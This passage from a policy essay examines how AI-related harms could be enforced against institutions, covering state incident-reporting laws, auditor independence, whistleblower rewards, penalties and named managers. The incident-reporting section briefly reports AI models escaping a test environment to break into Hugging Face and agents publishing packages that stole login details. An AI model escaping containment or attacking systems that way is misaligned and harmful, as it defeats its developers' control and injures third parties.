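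The institutions in both countries eventually faced intense scrutiny. If "enforcement" includes inquiries, resignations and compensation, the forecast that institutions will escape it is wrong about these two scandals. The forecast is more accurate if enforcement means personal penalties, because claimants lost money they needed to live on, while the people who designed and defended the systems mostly lost positions or reputations.

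### Duties without rights in North Carolina

Several governments in the US keep lists of the AI systems their agencies use. A list can help officials supervise the systems, but it does not alone let a claimant challenge a decision.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference in 49 documents from 19 states. It focuses on North Carolina, the source of 31 of the documents, and includes interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council. It records whether each rule was in force in September 2026 and whether it imposed a duty on an agency or gave a right to an affected person.

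North Carolina's agencies must inventory and monitor their AI systems and notify people whom a system may affect. The document that sets these requirements also says it creates no right anyone can enforce against the state, so a person who gets no notice cannot use it to demand one. The researchers found no rule in force that gave people a specific right to challenge or correct the state's AI-assisted decisions.

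The table shows how the remedies in the state's laws, bills and plans vary with who is responsible.

| Harm | Responsible party | Remedy | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made sexual images of minors, and altered private images | Individual offender | Criminal charges, and a lawsuit by the person shown | In force |
| Mistakes by professionals who use AI | The professional | Sole liability to the client, with the developer protected | Proposed |
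| AI safety incidents | Developer | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Proposed |
| Errors in benefits decisions | State agency | A person makes the final decision, but there is no new way to complain | Advisory |

The remedies now in force apply only to individual offenders, and those that would apply to agencies are the weakest. The bill on professionals could also create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone by making a doctor or lawyer responsible for a defect in software they did not design. Neither this bill nor the one on safety incidents has advanced since 2025.

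A governor can order agencies to make a list, but a new right to sue needs legislation, and a complaints office needs staff. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Gaikwad and colleagues do not conclude that officials set out to protect themselves.

Someone who loses public assistance in North Carolina can already appeal to the county, then the state, then a court. But a person who does not know AI was involved has little reason to ask how it worked. The state's plan recommends, but does not require, disclosing the use of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027. North Carolina's record may not be typical of other states.

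In 2024 the federal government told its agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. The replacement policy of April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept those for AI inventories, human oversight and appeals.

Inventories can be incomplete too. State auditors criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to decide which of their own tools to report, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

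### Rules that keep moving

Colorado's AI Act would have required deployers as well as developers to use "reasonable care" from the end of June 2026. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The original duties therefore never took effect, and any employer that had prepared for them had to start again with a different law.

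The EU changed its timetable even later. Its duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 29 June, the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, gave final approval to delaying them until December 2027, Gardhouse and colleagues note.

The postponed rules require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. That notice could give a rejected applicant in Europe the kind of lead Mary Louis had in Massachusetts. Until the rules take effect, applicants can rely on older discrimination and data protection law. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, but an employer can argue that it does not apply if a recruiter approved the software's choice.

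## How enforcement could be designed to reach institutions

Reporting rules and audits can help enforcers who don't know what happens inside companies and agencies. They help much less when an office already has good evidence against a company but still prefers to bring cases against individual users. That office needs different staffing, penalties or measures of success.

### Reporting deadlines

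Australian officials learned of the Medicare breach about three months late. Three US states now set reporting deadlines for developers of the largest AI models. The table draws on California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026); IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

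| State | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Law applies from | First anonymised summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering it | January 2026 | 2027 |
| New York | 72 hours | January 2027 | 2028 |
| Illinois | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened | January 2027 | By January 2029 |

A short reporting deadline achieves little if the law does not count the event as an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that three of the four kinds of incident in California's SB 53 require physical harm or enormous financial damage. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), the developer need not report the theft unless it causes death or injury. Illinois uses nearly the same definitions. The Medicare breach, which apparently injured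 nobody, would probably not have counted as an incident in either state.

The reports can also contain very little detail. In California, a developer has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets.

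The EU's definition is broader in that it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination. But legislators wrote it for finished AI systems, and it fits the underlying models poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office, but did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a library of shared software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. The Institute for Law & AI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

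The institute wants California to require reports of events that are easy to recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, even if no one is hurt. It also wants the state to be able to investigate incidents and warn other developers with the same weakness. Because a company that looks less carefully will find fewer incidents, the institute also proposes requiring companies to maintain reasonable detection procedures.

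Aviation has a way to make people less afraid to report mistakes. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for US aviation since 1976, and it receives tens of thousands of reports a year. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. However, a pilot's colleagues can report the same event, whereas an AI developer may control everything outsiders hear about an incident. A similar promise to AI companies could let them escape deserved penalties by confessing first. The promise would be safer if it covered only accidents and left victims free to sue.

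### Logs and notices

An investigator can do little with a complaint about an AI hiring system if the employer has already deleted the records. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems in areas such as hiring to keep the logs those systems automatically generate for at least six months. That could be too short for an applicant who takes a year to find a lawyer, unless another law requires the employer to keep them longer.

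A log also needs to include the information required to test for discrimination. The plaintiffs' expert in the Workday case reportedly could not analyse age because it was missing from the data. Employers may have good privacy reasons for not asking about age or race, but a regulator could sometimes estimate these traits from hiring logs, as researchers estimated race when they found the racial gap in tax audits.

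Among the cases described earlier, the best evidence that notices help is Mary Louis's suit against SafeRent, which began with a notice, but one case is not enough to establish how often notices lead to a remedy. If every job advertisement includes a notice that the employer "may use AI", applicants will learn to ignore it. A notice would be more useful if it came with the rejection, named the software supplier and explained how to ask for a review.

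### What whistleblowers risk and gain

Employees can reveal harm that neither victims nor regulators can see. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts in detecting them, and detection did not depend mainly on obvious candidates such as investors, auditors and the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward. The study could not include undiscovered frauds, so it may miss the companies where employees were most afraid to speak.

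Whistleblowers' fear is reasonable. Bankhead (2010) describes interviews with more than two dozen people who reported health-care fraud. Many lost their jobs or faced financial ruin, divorce or illness, and cases could last for years.

California and Illinois forbid developers to punish certain employees for reporting dangers or violations, but protection depends on the employee's job and what they report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. When a catastrophic risk breaks no law, only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents are protected for reporting it, and it isn't clear exactly who that includes. An engineer in another department might see the danger first and be unsure whether it is safe to report it.

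Money can compensate for some of the risk. The US False Claims Act lets people sue companies that have cheated the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers. Their share is usually 15% to 25% if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not. After Congress strengthened the law in 1986, these suits rose from fewer than ten a year to more than 400. People who go ahead without the department risk their own time and money, which discourages weak claims but also some good ones.

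The False Claims Act could cover a company that lies to a government agency about the AI it sells, but not an employer whose software rejects older applicants. An award for reporting violations of SB 53 would need a new law. Because SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, a 20% share would be at most $200,000, which may be less than a year's pay for a safety researcher at a leading developer. Under the EU's penalties for large companies, the same share could be tens of millions of euros. Awards that big might tempt employees to wait until the harm had grown, so legislators would need to cap them and reward early reports.

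### Who chooses the auditor

An independent auditor can look for problems before anyone complains. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. According to the California Assembly, a July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

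The most relevant experiment took place in Gujarat, the Indian state where researchers also tested inspections. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit annual pollution audits. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a full audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

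The researchers randomly placed about half the plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

The share of readings that falsely showed a plant within the legal limit fell from 29% under the old rules to about 6% under the new ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

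The plants under the new rules also polluted less. The largest reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had reliable evidence. Accurate audits would probably have had less effect if nobody had been willing to act on them.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor paid very little might still skip the work.

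| | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a set rate | The developer |
| Independent repeat checks | Little oversight | 20% of readings | None required |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None |

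Illinois has chosen a system much closer to Gujarat's old rules. It forbids developers to tie an auditor's pay to the result or to hire an auditor with a financial interest in the company. But an auditor who wants the same work next year still has a reason to please the client. Gujarat's old rules had safeguards too. Auditors could lose their certification for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

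Illinois could have a state agency assign the auditors without finding a new source of money. The state will already charge large developers for the cost of running the law, so legislators could have them pay for audits through the same agency. Random assignment would be harder than it was in Gujarat, because few firms understand the largest models and some of those firms may already work for a developer.

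A second audit of an AI company would also be harder to interpret than a second measurement of a chimney's emissions, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether the company's precautions were adequate. Repeat checks would work best on facts, such as whether a developer ran a promised test before release and what the result was.

Auditors need to see more than a model's answers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how a company can get around some tests by switching between models. For example, a rule might require a medical system to be at least 70% accurate for both younger and older patients. If one model scores 90% for younger patients and 60% for older ones, and another scores the reverse, both fail. But if the company sends each patient to one of the two at random, the average accuracy is 75% for both groups and the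 system passes, although neither model has improved.

According to one theorem, a regulator who sees only test results can keep out every non-compliant company and admit every compliant one only if no mix of failing systems can pass. Rules that set a minimum for several groups often don't meet this condition. The regulator could make the rule stricter, but that would exclude some compliant companies. An auditor with access to the company's systems could see that it was switching between failing models.

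The Illinois law gives auditors access to the materials they reasonably need, but lets developers stop them from taking notes or making copies. The attorney general can ask for the full report, but only with the redactions the law permits. Important evidence could therefore stay inside the company.

Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The promises are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Annual audits may also miss problems with AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional oversight is poorly suited to systems that act for long periods on their own. The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, so they would not detect a biased hiring program.

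### Reserving staff for large cases

Better information makes cases against institutions cheaper to bring, but cases against individual users may still cost less. An enforcer can protect the institutional cases by assigning them staff who cannot be moved to other work.

The office in the earlier example has 20,000 staff hours a year. A user case takes 200 hours and succeeds 90% of the time, while an institutional case takes 10,000 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The table shows what happens if the office reserves half its hours for institutions. One unit of harm equals the harm in an average user case.

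| Invented figures | All hours on users | Half the hours reserved |
|---|---|---|
| User cases | 100 | 50 |
| Institutional cases | 0 | 1 |
| Expected convictions of users | 90 | 45 |
| Expected wins against institutions | 0 | 0.4 |
| Harm addressed if an institution does 50 times as much harm as a user | 90 | 65 |
| Harm addressed if an institution does 900 times as much | 90 | 405 |

Convictions of users fall by half either way. If an institution does 50 times as much harm as a user, its case adds an expected 20 units (0.4 × 50), less than the 45 units lost from user cases. If it does 900 times as much harm, its case adds an expected 360 units, and the office addresses four and a half times as much harm as before.

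The loss is smaller if the office drops the least serious user cases. Suppose the worst 50 users did 80% of the harm in the 100 cases. The office would still address 72 units of harm by users (0.9 × 80). Adding the 20 units from the institution brings the total to 92, compared with 90 if the office had spent all its time on users.

The office has a 60% chance of losing its one institutional case in the first year, and a government that judged it on that year alone would probably close it. Over five years it could expect to win two of five cases, and if the cases were independent, it would have only about an 8% chance of losing them all. But it would also convict 225 fewer users, some of whom might have gone on to defraud or humiliate other people.

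A specialised agency can penalise large companies without establishing which individuals were responsible. Britain's Serious Fraud Office handles only serious or complex fraud, bribery and corruption. In 2017 it reached deferred prosecution agreements with the engine maker Rolls-Royce, which agreed to pay £497 million, and with a subsidiary of the supermarket chain Tesco, which paid a £129 million penalty. It later dropped its investigation of individuals at Rolls-Royce, and the courts acquitted three former Tesco executives.

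### Choosing by harm, with some random checks

Reserved staff still need a way to choose cases. Ranking suspected violations by expected harm would stop an office from choosing cases only for their chance of success. For example, the office could multiply the number of people affected by the average loss and by the share of that loss a successful case would prevent or repair. The Gujarat inspection experiment suggests that officials with local knowledge can find worse offenders than random visits do.

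Their estimates would still be poor for harm that nobody reports. The office should therefore spend a small part of its time examining employers, insurers and agencies picked at random. Economists used the IRS's random research audits to find problems with how the IRS chose its ordinary audits.

Even a modest sample can be informative. If a regulator thoroughly inspected 60 randomly chosen employers and found no unlawful screening, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of employers were breaking the law. If it instead found 12 violations, New York City's claim to have seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance would look much weaker.

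Random checks can fail if inspectors cannot demand records without a complaint or lack the expertise to understand them. The checks also burden law-abiding organisations. Inspectors could limit that burden by first asking for a small set of records and returning only if something looked wrong.

### Publishing who gets sanctioned

Agencies could report sanctions by the defendant's role and size, along with staff hours and the number of cases they declined, rather than only case numbers or total fines. An office with 98% of its cases against users could then show that it spent half its time pursuing an institution.

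The evidence that this would change officials' choices is indirect. Okafor found that sentencing patterns changed in prosecutors' election years, which suggests that officials respond to what the public notices. The U.S. Sentencing Commission already breaks down convicted organisations by number of employees, yet most of those convicted are still small.

New measures can also distort enforcement. An agency criticised for ignoring large companies might split one case into several, or bring a weak one just before its annual report. Staff hours are harder to inflate without doing any work, though an office could still waste them. Reporting declined cases would need care, because it would be unfair to name a company that officials had investigated and cleared.

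### Letting injured people sue

When a public enforcer has too few staff or too little interest, a private right of action lets someone else bring the case. Illinois (since 2008) and Texas (since 2009) both restrict companies from collecting fingerprints and face scans without consent. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, but in Illinois people can sue for fixed damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving that they lost money.

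Private lawyers in Illinois sued Facebook in 2015 over software that recognised faces in photographs, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. Texas brought the first case under its own law seven years later, in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The Illinois suit may have encouraged Texas to act.

Many other Illinois suits had less powerful targets, such as employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that each scan could be a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The court acknowledged the concern about such large sums and suggested that legislators look at it. The next year, legislators limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company.

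A private right to sue over AI would work best with fixed damages, because a rejected job applicant, for example, often cannot prove they would otherwise have been hired. Legislators would need to cap total damages and stop companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions.

### Penalties that grow with the company

Paying a small fixed penalty can be cheaper than obeying the law. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might save $5 million by skipping a safety test. If the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out and can fine the company at most $1 million, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. Setting the maximum fine at 3% of revenue would raise that limit to $60 million. Even if the regulator imposed only a tenth of the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $6 million, more than the company saved.

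Data protection law shows how much larger fines can be when the law sets a higher limit. In 2018 Britain's regulator fined Facebook £500,000 over the Cambridge Analytica affair, the most the old law allowed. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under EU rules that allow fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The violations were different, so the comparison doesn't show how well a higher limit deters.

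A higher maximum fine does not force an enforcer to use it, and it gives a company more reason to fight the case. Turnover is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up with little revenue could release a harmful model, while a supermarket with huge sales could make a minor mistake. The law needs a fixed sum as an alternative for small companies, and penalties that reflect the seriousness of the violation. Orders to change the system and compensate people would usually make more sense than fines for public agencies, which have no profits to protect.

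### Naming a responsible manager

The law can make an organisation record in advance who is responsible for what. Since 2016, UK banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank properly managed the risks of relying on its supplier. They did not have to prove that he wanted the system to fail. They could also fine him after he had left the bank, whereas the Australian public service could not punish officials who had left after Robodebt.

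A similar rule for AI could require a developer to name the executive who approves each model's release, and an employer to name the executive responsible for its hiring software. Illinois's law will require auditors to assess whether a developer has given senior staff enough authority to carry out its safety policies, but the law's penalties fall on the company.

British regulators have used their power over senior managers sparingly, so the rules may mainly affect what managers check and write down. Some of that effort could produce paperwork rather than safer decisions. A company could also name someone with little real authority, which would create another of Elish's moral crumple zones. To prevent this, the law should require companies to name someone who controls the budget and can stop the system.

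### When provider liability leads to more user cases

Making providers liable may also expose more users to prosecution. A company that could pay heavily for what its customers do has a reason to watch them more closely, keep more records and report more customers. Telegram similarly began handing over user data in South Korea when it came under pressure.

Some of those users deserve prosecution, and better reporting can help victims, but monitoring also affects innocent people. If 1,000 of a service's million users were breaking the law, software that flags 90% of offenders and 0.5% of everyone else would flag 900 offenders and 4,995 innocent people. About 85% of those flagged would be innocent. If the company reported all of them to avoid liability, police would waste much of their time and some innocent users could face searches.

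Holding an AI company liable can also reduce cases against users, if it leads the company to block harmful requests before anyone makes an illegal image. A duty to build reasonable safeguards would encourage this kind of prevention, but judging companies by how many reports they file would encourage them to monitor users more closely. Legislators could also require a person to review each report before a company sends it, and stop companies from using indemnity clauses like xAI's to make users pay for the company's own failures.

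### Small firms and weak cases

Large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits, logs and legal advice more easily than small ones. A $500,000 audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million a year, but 10% at one earning $5 million. The Illinois audit duty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which protects small developers but leaves out any small company with a dangerous model. For a "nudify" app, a simple ban would be cheaper to follow and enforce than an annual audit.

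Setting a quota for institutional cases is riskier than reserving staff time for them. An office that must bring one such case a year may choose the weakest institution it can find, accept a token settlement to meet the year-end deadline, or charge a company that prosecutors would otherwise have cleared. Reserving hours avoids some of this pressure, especially if the office can carry unused hours into the next year. Senior lawyers should still be free to drop a case when the evidence is poor.

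### Which measures fit which position

Some people expect enforcers to pursue users instead of institutions because institutional cases take so much work. Reserved staff and better performance measures should matter most to them. Logs and audits would also help by reducing the work. If they cut an institutional case from 10,000 hours to 5,000, the break-even point in the earlier example would fall from 112.5 times the harm of a user case to about 56 times.

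Reserving staff for cases against institutions matters less if private lawyers and ambitious officials are already eager to bring them. Notices and logs would give those lawyers clients and evidence for harms that now stay hidden, and a right to fixed damages would make more of the cases worth taking. Penalties based on turnover would give public enforcers more to gain from a large case.

The argument from blame supports naming responsible managers and protecting whistleblowers, because both can help show what powerful people knew. It is also compatible with audits and civil fines, which do not treat a company as a criminal. It is a good reason not to convict a developer merely because a customer used its product in a crime, and not to adopt any quota that puts the balance between types of defendant ahead of the evidence against them.
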